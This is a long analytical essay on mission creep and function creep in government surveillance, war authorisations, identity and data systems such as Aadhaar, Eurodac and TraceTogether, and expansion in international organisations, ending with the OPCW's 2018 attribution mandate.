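Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. Congress passed it in 2008, partly to give a legal basis to a programme President Bush had started after the September 11 attacks, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also receive messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search for those Americans by name, phone number or email address.

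According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff used this access to make more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for protesters, journalists, crime victims and donors to a congressional campaign. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a critic of the programme, told Congress that searches for Americans went against its original intent. Goitein (2026) also argued that the FBI may have undercounted these searches.

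The official totals then fell sharply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. According to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*, the intelligence agencies attribute the fall to a 2024 law that required tighter controls, banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and made staff more cautious. The law can't fully explain the fall, because the number had already halved in 2023. The FBI had tightened its own rules before then, and section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023.

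Some of the reported fall in searches may not be real. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Its ruling remains secret, so the public doesn't know how many of these searches the totals leave out.

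### A war authorisation with no end date

One week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed an authorisation to use force against those who planned, carried out or aided them, or harboured the people responsible. It named no country and had no expiry date. Later administrations read it as covering Al-Qaida's "associated forces", a phrase that isn't in the text. Presidents have used this reading to justify force against Somalia's al-Shabaab, which barely existed in 2001, and since 2014 against Islamic State, which Al-Qaida had publicly disowned. Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project counted 22 countries in which the government had cited the authorisation by 2021.

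The Obama administration argued that Islamic State had grown out of Al-Qaida's Iraqi branch and was continuing the same fight. That was a reasonable account of the group's history, but the same argument could cover any future splinter group. Obama asked Congress for a separate authorisation in 2015. Congress paid for the campaign but never voted on his request. In December 2025 it repealed the authorisations for the two wars against Iraq but left the 2001 authorisation in place.

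### Who chose the new uses

The improper FBI searches came from within the agency, and no president or legislator had asked its analysts to look up campaign donors. By contrast, politicians chose to fight Islamic State under the 2001 authorisation, to impose tariffs under IEEPA, and to put French emergency powers into ordinary law. Politicians and officials both played a part in the phone records programme. Bush secretly ordered the collection in 2001, and government lawyers later found a legal basis for it that the court accepted.

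The FBI's searches seem to have been easier to correct than the war authorisation. Tighter rules and a requirement to record the reason for each search cut the logged total by 94 per cent in three years. Nobody has similarly curbed the war authorisation, which lets the president act without asking Congress for permission and spares Congress a difficult vote.

On the four-question test, the French law and the delayed-notice warrants are legitimate, because elected legislators openly approved them. Powers can therefore grow and stay in place without mission creep, if a legislature decides to keep them. The phone records programme was mission creep, because many legislators didn't know what they were renewing. So were the improper FBI searches, which broke the existing rules. The war against Islamic State is a closer case. Congress knowingly funded it, but it had a new enemy, no end date and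 no new safeguards, so on balance it counts as mission creep.

### When sunset clauses led to a real review

The usual remedy for a ratchet is a *sunset clause*, a rule that a power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. It does little if the person who holds the power can also renew it, as presidents do with national emergencies every year. Even when legislators have to vote, they may make the power permanent, as Congress did in 2006 with 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that were about to expire. Congress also renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, and section 702 in 2012, with almost no changes.

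Deadlines led to more serious reviews in 2015 and 2024. The public had learned about particular abuses from Snowden before the 2015 review and from declassified court rulings before the 2024 one. Both times, sceptics in both parties also had enough votes to threaten the renewal. In 2011 few people knew about the phone records programme, so most members of Congress had no reason to use the deadline to debate the power.

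Governments can also use an expiry deadline to seek broader powers. According to Goitein, the 2024 law that restricted FBI searches greatly widened the range of companies the government could compel to help with surveillance.

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. Congress gave it two short extensions while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the program's data for information about Americans. In late April the House passed a renewal until 2029 with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Trump had meanwhile named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats withdrew their support, and another short extension failed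 in the House 198–218.

Shutt notes in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline. Members had argued about warrants for months, but a dispute over an appointment ended the talks.

Collection continued after the lapse, because the law allows it until the surveillance court's latest yearly approval runs out on 17 March 2027. The new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected. Supporters wanted to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups objected that this would prevent a proper debate and vote, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By late November, Congress had settled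 neither the renewal nor the warrant question. The 2015 deadline had put more pressure on Congress, because the NSA had to stop collecting phone records when section 215 expired.

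## Why are identity and data systems put to new uses?

FBI staff could look up campaign donors because the NSA had already collected the messages. Records that have nothing to do with spying are reused in much the same way. Suppose the residents of a building replace their keys with electronic fobs so that the guard can see who has entered the bicycle room. The system also logs every use of the front door. A few months later, a landlord asks the guard which tenants have overnight visitors, and a divorce lawyer asks when somebody's husband came home. Nobody would have paid for a system to answer these questions, but the guard can now answer them in a minute.

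Using a data or identification system for something other than its original purpose is usually called *function creep*. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. He defined it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

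A system's *proper activity* is the job people think it ought to do, which may be much less than it can do. The fob system can list overnight visitors, but that isn't its job. The change is *transformative* if it makes the system a different kind of thing, as when a log kept to protect bicycles becomes a way of watching residents. It is *imperceptible* if each step looks like a little more of the same. "Therewith contestable" means that people have grounds to object because a big change has happened without the debate it needed. Koops uses this condition to separate function creep from innovation, which can change a system just as much. Under his definition, a new use isn't function creep if legislators recognise it as a major change and debate it openly, even if it is a bad idea.

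In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, Kornweitz argues that creep is normal rather than exceptional for face recognition and similar systems, because they are "built to be repurposed". One of the essay's examples is the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government. The possibility of a new use was enough to frighten them, although the system's function had not changed and the Programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data.

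Kornweitz is right that anyone who sets up such a system should expect requests for other uses. But the technology doesn't determine which requests succeed. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen describe research by Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep partly to creative users rather than to anything inherent in the technology. If reuse were automatic, it would also be hard to explain why some records have been used only for their original purpose for decades.

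### Why a new use is cheap

A data system can take years to build, but reusing it may take a single query. Economists call the cost of one more use the *marginal cost*, and for data it is often close to zero. Suppose a government spends €100 million on fingerprinting everyone who claims asylum. The police would never get €100 million to solve thirty extra burglaries a year. But once the database exists, they may need only €1 million to connect to it, and a minister who refuses has to explain why those burglaries are going unsolved.

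The same software also suits many jobs. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who observed that the tools for spotting bad credit risks and disloyal phone customers also work for tracking terrorists. Andrejevic thought this made reuse "all but irresistible". *Digital identity architectures* (2023) points out that it is difficult to constrain an organisation's use of data once it has collected them.

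The benefit of a new use is usually easy to see, such as an arrest or a stopped fraud. The harm tends to be spread over many people, most of whom the decision-maker never meets. Vollers (2026), in *ICE Is Using Medicaid Data to Find Out Where Immigrants Live*, reported on the effects of giving Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) records from Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient at a Chicago clinic put off her first prenatal visit until the last third of her pregnancy because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid could lead to her husband's deportation. Such harm is also hard to prove in court. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, a New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information because the nonprofits challenging it hadn't shown irreparable harm.

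### The Social Security number

In 1936 the US government began giving workers Social Security numbers so that it could record their earnings and calculate their pensions. From 1946 to 1972 Social Security cards carried the words "not for identification".

In 1943, when about 70 million people had a Social Security number, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system for numbering people's accounts, in the interest of "economy and orderly administration". Few agencies did so until they had computers. The tax authority adopted the number in 1962 and the Army and Air Force in 1969, and a 1970 law led banks to collect it.

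Congress tried to slow the spread of the Social Security number with the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids government agencies to deny people a right or benefit for refusing to give their number. But the Act exempted uses required by federal statute and older systems that already had a legal basis. Two years later Congress let states demand the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

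Each of these decisions to reuse the Social Security number saved someone from having to create another one. Together they gave the country something close to a national identity number, though it had never openly chosen to have one. It is a poor one because many businesses treat knowing the number as proof of identity, even though thousands of clerks can look it up. In 2017 hackers stole the numbers of more than 140 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Reversing even one use takes years. In 2015 Congress told Medicare, the health programme for older people, to remove the numbers from its cards, and the change took until 2019.

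### Aadhaar

India set up an authority in 2009 to give every resident a 12-digit number, Aadhaar, linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The main aim was to stop fraud and duplication in welfare. Parliament did not pass a law governing the system until 2016, when about a billion people had already enrolled.

India's Supreme Court tried to hold the Aadhaar identity system to its original purpose. In 2013 it said that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number, and in 2015 it restricted the number's use to a few welfare schemes. But a 2016 law gave the government a firmer legal basis for the system, and by 2017 officials were requiring the number for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones.

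In September 2018 the Court upheld most of the law by four votes to one. The government could require Aadhaar for welfare and tax returns, but not for bank accounts or phones, and private companies could no longer demand it under a contract. The judges also reduced the time limit for keeping the authority's records of each identity check from five years to six months. Justice Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole law, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house couldn't block.

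In 2019 Parliament loosened the limits on companies by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private bodies apply to use it for a wide range of services. Unlike before the judgment, the customer can refuse, though refusing may be inconvenient.

The fingerprints and iris scans have had better protection. In 2014 a court ordered the authority to give biometric data to investigators in a rape case. The authority appealed, and the Supreme Court suspended the order. The 2016 law then banned sharing the core biometric data with anyone for any reason. Officials have found this ban easier to apply than the vaguer idea that Aadhaar is for welfare, because nobody has to argue about whether a new purpose is close enough to the old one.

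### Eurodac

Eurodac began operating in January 2003 as a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. EU rules usually make one country responsible for each claim, often the one where the person first entered. The database shows whether another country has already registered someone.

*How to Do It Right* (2022) calls Eurodac a famous example of function creep. Police gained access over a decade after the system was created, not soon after, as the paper says. A 2013 regulation let national police forces and Europol search the fingerprints from July 2015, but only for terrorism and other serious crimes and only after checking certain other databases.

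The newest regulation, adopted in May 2024 and due to apply from 12 June 2026, goes much further. It lowers the minimum age for taking biometric data from 14 to six and adds facial images, names and identity documents. It also makes controlling irregular migration a purpose in its own right. The EU will keep irregular border-crossers' data for five years, up from 18 months. Menezes Queiroz (2019), in *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law*, had already warned that such databases encourage governments to treat asylum seekers, irregular migrants and criminals in the same way.

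The EU's legislators approved all of this in public, so the change wasn't imperceptible in Koops's sense. But asylum seekers had no vote on it. The people a data system harms often aren't its principal, so the principal's open approval protects them less than it would protect residents who vote on their own guard.

### TraceTogether

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones, and later small tokens, recorded other devices nearby. People who caught COVID-19 uploaded their records so that officials could trace their contacts. In June the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were "purely for contact tracing".

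In January 2021, when almost four-fifths of residents were taking part, another minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations. The ordinary criminal procedure law let them order people to hand over almost any information. Balakrishnan said he hadn't thought of that law when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

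After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law within a month that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder and terrorism. The law restricted police more than before, but still allowed them more access than had been promised. In early 2023 the health ministry shut the system down and deleted the data, except for records in the murder case.

### Tax, health and food-aid records

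In 2025 the Trump administration began seeking records from other government programmes to help it find people to deport. Tax, health and food-aid records had different legal protections, so it is useful to compare how each was treated.

Tax records had the strongest protection. After Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. In 2025 the IRS nevertheless agreed to help ICE, which asked for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a court stopped it, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* in The Straits Times. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it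 wasn't a real postal code.

Two appeals panels reached different results on the IRS's sharing of taxpayer addresses with ICE. In February 2026, one refused to block it because the law lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. In September, another upheld an order against the bulk procedure in a separate case. The judges objected that the procedure automated the review of millions of records without checking individual requests, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. Congress had written the conditions for officials who would ask about one person at a time, and the work of making each request had limited how many they made.

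Limits on sharing Medicaid records depended more on habit. The agency that runs the programme had long declined to share patients' data with ICE, and ICE's own policy since at least 2013 had been not to use the data for immigration enforcement, according to MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). Officials dropped these policies in the summer of 2025. An unannounced agreement that July gave the Department of Homeland Security daily access to the details of 77 million people, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*.

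Twenty-two states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked officials from sharing those states' data. In December he ruled that officials could share basic details, such as addresses, about immigrants in the country illegally, because a statute clearly allowed it. They could not share health information or data on citizens and lawful immigrants from those states. Vollers notes that the ruling placed no limits on data from the 28 states that hadn't sued.

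Even the narrower rule proved hard to follow. In January 2026 Medicaid officials improperly sent ICE data on millions of people, and ICE passed the data to Palantir, whose software shows agents the homes of people who may be deportable. Palantir said it had purged the dataset, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. The Justice Department later admitted that Medicaid officials had accidentally sent ICE the dataset again. Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* that in September the judge was still telling the two sides to agree on what his order covered.

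State governments hold the food-aid records, so federal officials had to ask for them. A judge blocked the demand in 2025 after 22 states sued. The Department of Agriculture then threatened to stop paying the states' administrative costs and proposed new data-protection rules. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Second Court Order Blocking Trump Administration’s Demands*, a statement by one of the winning parties, the judge found in February 2026 that the states had been right to reject these rules, which would have allowed sharing for unrelated purposes. The states that sued could go to court before losing control of the data because they still held it. But most states had already complied, according to the Associated Press' *A judge says she’ll rule that the US still cannot force states* (2026).

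### Census confidentiality

The census is the best-known American example of a purpose limit that failed and then recovered. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the Army tables showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each small area and, in some cities, on each block. The Army used such tables when it forced about 120,000 people from their homes. The tables contained no names, so a rule that protected only individual answers couldn't have prevented this use.

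In March 1942 Congress suspended that rule as well, allowing officials to pass on individual records for the war effort. In 1943 the Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The public learned of this only in 2007, when the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published the evidence.

The wartime exception ended in 1947. The law now lets the Bureau use people's answers only for statistics, and no other agency can use them against the person who gave them. Staff who disclose answers face up to five years in prison. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to make the Bureau release address lists even to local governments that wanted to challenge its count. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act hadn't overridden these protections. No comparable release of names has come to light since 1943.

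The Bureau has a strong reason to defend the rule, because people who fear the police may not answer the census. Yet the IRS also depends on public trust, and that didn't stop it from sharing addresses. Unlike the tax law, the census law has no exception for criminal investigations that officials could stretch, but Congress could suspend it again, as it did in 1942. For the 2020 census, the Bureau also added small random errors to many of its published figures, because computers can now be used to work out individual answers by combining accurate tables.

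### Legal limits compared with missing data

European data protection law restricts function creep through a general rule called *purpose limitation*. An organisation must state its purpose when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists exceptions, including the person's consent. How strict the rule is also depends on how the organisation words its purpose. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) criticises advertising companies for stating purposes as broad as matching data with other sources, but warns that very narrow purposes could rule out even useful changes.

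Governments can also remove a purpose limit once it gets in the way. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes how Sweden reduced the separation between signals intelligence and police work in steps that each solved a practical problem. In 2008 the government let its signals intelligence agency tap cables crossing the border, but kept the police from directing the collection. In 2013 the police gained that power, but could not receive reports on matters under criminal investigation. This meant they would lose access just as a suspected terrorist plot became serious enough to investigate, so in 2019 the government dropped the restriction and banned only the use of the reports within such investigations.

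On the four-question test, Eurodac's growth and most later uses of the Social Security number are legitimate, because legislators openly approved them. Police access to TraceTogether was mission creep until Parliament voted on it, because the public had agreed to a different purpose. The bulk sharing of tax records was mission creep because it broke the law. The unannounced Medicaid agreement was also mission creep, although part of the sharing had a legal basis. Nearly all these systems do badly on reversibility, because an agent who has seen an address still knows it after the government withdraws permission to use it.

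Legal limits stopped further bulk sharing by the IRS, kept Indian companies from demanding Aadhaar and have protected census answers for decades. But courts often acted only after someone had found out about the new use, by which time the data had already moved.

Germany's two main contact-tracing apps show how the reuse of data depends on what data exist. The Luca app stored visitors' contact details centrally in encrypted form. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a death obtained the details of 21 people through the local health office, although federal law forbade it. The government's own Corona-Warn-App kept its record of encounters on each person's phone and had no central list of names, so the police had no similar data to request.

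Deletion offers the same protection from the day it happens, provided nobody has kept a copy. Cryptographers are also working on credentials that can be used only for a specified purpose. In *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026), for example, a payment credential can be limited to one merchant, a maximum amount and a period of time. The paper cautions that cryptography can't guarantee that the declared use matches what people intended. If the declared purpose of the residents' fob system is "building security", a perfectly enforced limit would still let the guard track overnight visitors.

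These methods also make the data less useful. The Corona-Warn-App gave health officials less information about where people were catching the virus, and Eurodac couldn't match claims between countries if each fingerprint stayed on the applicant's phone. An AI enforcer searching for hidden weapons would have a similar problem, because it would have to collect the data it needed for the search.

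## Who drives expansion, those who grant the mandate or those who hold it?

The American tax authority handed over immigrants' addresses, as the administration wanted, but FBI analysts searched for campaign donors without being told to. *Principal–agent theory* covers both cases because it allows for principals that ask for more work and agents that push for it.

### Why agents might want more work

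The economist William Niskanen made the best-known case that those who hold the mandate drive expansion in 1971. He assumed that officials want larger budgets, which bring promotions and prestige, and that politicians know what a service is worth to them but not what it costs to provide. Officials can then present politicians with an oversized budget as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose each hour that the guard patrols costs the residents €10. The first hour is worth €19 to them, the second €17, the third €15, and so on down to €1 for the tenth. They would do best to buy five hours, which are worth €75 and cost €50. But if the guard insists that the job takes ten hours or can't be done at all, the residents pay €100 for hours worth €100, so they gain nothing but have no reason to refuse. Niskanen's simplest model also produces a service twice as large as it should be.

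This only works if the residents can't get a quote for five hours from someone else. It also predicts too many bicycle patrols rather than a move into parking tickets, so it explains the size of an agency better than its scope. And many officials' salaries depend very little on their agency's total budget.

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore gave a less cynical explanation in 1999. International officials have authority partly because they are experts, and this lets them influence what governments see as problems and solutions. Cortell and Peterson develop this idea in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, arguing that professional staff may come to see themselves as serving a wider community, such as everyone whose health the WHO is supposed to protect, as well as the governments that pay them. Such staff could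 expand their work in good faith.

Professional pride can also make staff resist expansion. In 1983 the WHO's head, Halfdan Mahler, warned developing countries not to lure the organisation into fields "beyond our constitutional competence". He feared that political fights would damage its medical work.

If agents drive expansion, we would expect staff to act first, to choose subjects that suit their budgets or training, and to keep going when powerful governments are indifferent.

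### Why principals might want it

Governments can have good reasons to give an existing organisation more work. It already has offices and staff, and a powerful member may find it easier to control than a new body. For example, Liu describes how Japan used the Asian Development Bank, where it has great influence, to promote low-carbon technology through a Japanese scheme. Japan would have found this harder at the World Bank.

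If principals drive expansion, it should follow the interests of powerful members and stop when those members lose interest. Principals should also take precautions when they hand over new powers, as EU governments did in the Amsterdam Treaty. The treaty gave new powers to the Commission, the Court and especially the European Parliament. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, describes the elaborate controls that came with them.

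Governments don't always give less freedom to officials who disagree with them. International officials often help to design new organisations, and *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that they gain discretion in this work even when they openly oppose what states want.

### What 630,500 job advertisements show

To find out who starts expansion, Liu collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 international organisations posted between 2007 and 2024. An advertisement describes what a new employee will do. It is aimed at applicants rather than governments, so the organisation has less reason to exaggerate its work on a fashionable subject.

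Liu labelled 3,106 job advertisements by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest into 27 categories. A job that covered three subjects counted as a third for each, and Liu averaged these fractions to get each subject's share of an organisation's new work. By this measure, only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's work concerned energy, and much of the rest was on health, the environment and farming.

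The study uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. If climate work rose by 30 percentage points in one group and by 5 in the other, the estimated effect would be 25 points. This assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as the most powerful in each organisation, and measured that country's priorities mainly by how often its UN General Assembly speeches mentioned a subject.

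The results were large:

- After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some organisations' leading members took more interest in AI. These organisations' combined focus on AI and telecommunications rose by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group.
- Around the Paris climate negotiations of 2015, organisations whose leading members gave climate a higher priority increased their climate work by 27.5 per cent. Liu equates this with about 121 extra climate hires at each of 43 organisations.
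- In the year after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, the climate focus of American-led development organisations fell by about 26.1 points. For all American-led organisations the fall was 8.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

Organisations whose leading members showed little new interest in AI or climate didn't clearly expand into them.

Liu also interviewed 14 staff members, half of them senior, with experience of 11 organisations. They said new work usually began with senior managers trying to guess what their most powerful member would turn its attention to next. At the International Labour Organization, a senior leader favoured climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". At the Caribbean Development Bank, the staff and many members wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada wasn't interested, and they struggled to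 get the idea onto the agenda. The bank did more work on gender, which Canada did care about.

Managers might have expanded into new areas because donors were funding work there. To test this, Liu used 342,812 records of contributions that donors had reserved for particular purposes. Organisations that received more money for climate did not do more climate work one, two or three years later. This suggests that donors weren't directly driving the expansion through their funding, though it can't rule out private requests to directors. If managers act because they expect a powerful government to reward them, that government is influencing the expansion even if it never gives an order.

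The AI result is the weakest. Liu reclassified the United States, China and Indonesia by hand as countries that had not given global AI governance a higher priority, although their speeches mentioned AI. Liu had reasons, such as the American preference for leaving much of the governance to companies and domestic agencies, but these countries lead many organisations, so reclassifying them could have affected the result. AI also made up well under 1 per cent of the work described in the advertisements, so telecommunications probably accounts for most of the rise.

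For an enforcer, the bigger limitation is that job advertisements measure tasks, not coercive power. An organisation that hires 121 climate specialists can do more work on climate, but it still can't compel anyone to act. The Security Council's decision to impose counter-terrorism duties on every state would hardly show up in these data. Liu's study is therefore good evidence about which subjects organisations take up, but much weaker evidence about how they gain stronger powers to coerce.

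### From moving migrants to treating Ebola

At the International Organization for Migration (IOM), American wishes and staff initiative reinforced each other. Governments set up the IOM after the Second World War to resettle Europeans, and for decades it mostly arranged transport for migrants. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, huge numbers of foreign workers were stranded. Many were not legally refugees, so they were not clearly the UN refugee agency's responsibility, though it offered to lead the response. The United States preferred the IOM, whose staff were keen to help and knew how to move people. An IOM team arrived in Kuwait City on the American ambassador's plane.

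The IOM at first treated this as a one-off job. But in 1992 it started an emergency unit by training existing staff, which required no new money and so no decision by its members. By the time the secretariat proposed adding emergencies to the official strategy three years later, the IOM had worked in several more conflicts. Some members worried about duplicating other agencies' work, but none seriously opposed the proposal.

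By 2014 the United States was pushing the IOM to expand. It asked the IOM to help with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and insisted when the IOM hesitated out of fear for its staff. The IOM ended up managing treatment units and training border officials to screen travellers. When some members, especially the Netherlands, complained that this exceeded its mandate, its leaders replied that migration was relevant to many fields, and American praise helped to quieten the critics. The IOM later adopted a permanent framework for work on health and borders.

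An agent with no ambition to expand could have ended up in the IOM's position. The IOM depended almost entirely on project funding, so donors could add new work one project at a time without amending its constitution.

The move into bioethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, is harder to explain by the wishes of its most powerful member. UNESCO's staff took up the subject early, although they had no special expertise in it and it was closer to the work of other organisations. They recruited outside experts, and in 1993 UNESCO set up an international bioethics committee. The experts gave UNESCO knowledge and credibility, and helped keep a sensitive subject from becoming a political fight. Member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005.

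The United States was out of UNESCO from 1984 to 2003, so American priorities can't explain how this work began. Other governments did approve the declarations, which aren't legally binding. The case suggests that staff can find a new subject for themselves when governments have fairly little at stake. It also shows that an agent without expertise can still enter a field by borrowing experts.

### When members punish their agents

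In most of these cases the staff could count on some support from governments. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) looked for slack, where an agent acts against its principals' wishes, in 16 UN institutions, one of them at two dates. Slack is hard to observe, so they inferred it from members' responses, such as hiring an outside evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff.

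Eleven of the 17 cases showed slack. In nine of those, the secretariat largely controlled hiring and promotion. These nine organisations also either gave outside groups, such as charities and trade unions, wide access to their work, or had a vague mandate and a lot of authority spread among internal departments.

A precise mandate wasn't enough to prevent slack. Heldt and colleagues found slack at the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates radio frequencies and is their example of an institution with a clear mandate. The IAEA had none of the four features and showed no slack. The World Tourism Organization, which they studied twice, showed slack when its staffing rules favoured the secretariat, but not after a reorganisation that left the rules favouring its members. One before-and-after comparison can't establish much, but it fits the wider pattern.

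Slack isn't the same as mission creep, however. The UN's trade and development body received the highest slack score partly because of mismanagement. Members may also cut a budget for unrelated reasons. And the most powerful members won't punish an expansion they like, so this method may miss the growth they encouraged.

It can also be unclear whose wishes the agent has defied. When UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, by 107 votes to 14, most of the voting members got what they wanted. But the American government saw the admission as UNESCO's secretariat pursuing its own policy, and stopped paying its contributions.

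### How one state can protect an unauthorised expansion

Disagreement between principals can help an agent even if most of them oppose what it has done. Suppose three states share control of an enforcer, and we put the breadth of its work on a scale where higher numbers mean a wider range of problems. The mandate allows a breadth of 4. The enforcer starts working at 7 without asking anyone. Each state prefers whichever position is closer to its own ideal:

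| State | Ideal breadth | Distance from 4 | Distance from 7 | Prefers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

If a majority can decide, A and B vote to go back to 4. If the decision must be unanimous, C blocks it and the enforcer stays at 7. If the enforcer had asked for permission first, A and B would have refused. A unanimity rule therefore stops a formal move to 7 but lets C keep an informal one in place.

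How far a clever agent can go depends on the voting rule and the alternatives on offer. Suppose first that the only alternative is a return to 4. Under majority rule, the agent needs B's support, and B is equally happy with 4 and 6, so the agent can go almost to 6. Under unanimity, it needs only one state to block the return, and C would do so for anything below 12, which is far broader than even C wants. If the states can also vote for a compromise under unanimity, all three will agree to cut anything above 8 back to 8, so the agent can go only as far as C wants.

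An agent in this position has good reason to expand in a direction that at least one powerful member likes, which is roughly what Liu found. But the model assumes that the states know what the enforcer is doing and can make it obey their vote.

Cortell and Peterson reach a similar conclusion without the numbers. Staff can most easily act alone when they have plenty of discretion and many states must agree to reverse their actions. Those actions are likely to last if renegotiating the mandate requires unanimity. But when staff need approval before they act, the need to persuade many states restrains them. WHO staff helped bring about a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes in 1981 and a tobacco treaty in 2003, despite opposition from some powerful governments. They had to win over two-thirds of the voting members to extend the WHO's work, so this was openly approved adaptation rather than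 mission creep.

The European Economic Community came close to the model after 1966, when governments kept deciding by unanimity. The Commission struggled to get new laws passed, but the European Court of Justice became freer to interpret the treaty, because governments could overrule its interpretation only by unanimously amending the text.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which decides by consensus, had a similar experience. In a 1998 case against the United States, the WTO's appeal judges held that they could consider submissions from environmental groups, although only governments had taken part in disputes before. Many members objected, but the United States supported the practice and the members never agreed to overturn it. Later American governments accused the appeal judges of overreach on other matters. They couldn't get those rulings reversed, so they used the consensus rule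 to block the appointment of new judges. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear new appeals.

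## Which design features keep mandates narrow?

The World Trade Organization's members eventually restrained its appeal judges, but only by leaving the court with too few judges to function. A better design would keep an institution to its task without stopping it from doing that task. Governments have tried many features with this aim, and each has worked in some institutions and failed in others. The first example is the chemical weapons inspectorate, where several of these features failed at once.

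### Naming the attackers in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the 1993 treaty that bans these weapons. During the Syrian civil war, its inspectors investigated whether someone had used gas in an attack, but not who had done so. In 2015 the Security Council created a temporary joint UN–OPCW body to identify the attackers. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked its renewal in November 2017.

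Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, called the lack of anyone to assign blame a "major gap" and supported giving his own organisation the job (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Britain and its allies called a special conference of the members, which voted on 27 June 2018, by 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, to have OPCW staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), also lets staff do this elsewhere if a country investigating an attack on its own territory asks for help.

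Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, because doing so was part of the Council's power to coerce states. It said the OPCW could take on the task only if members amended the treaty (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions*, 2018). Russia was protecting an ally, but India also thought the change needed an amendment. India objected that the OPCW's head would gain "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and that the investigator would also become the judge (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK*, 2018).

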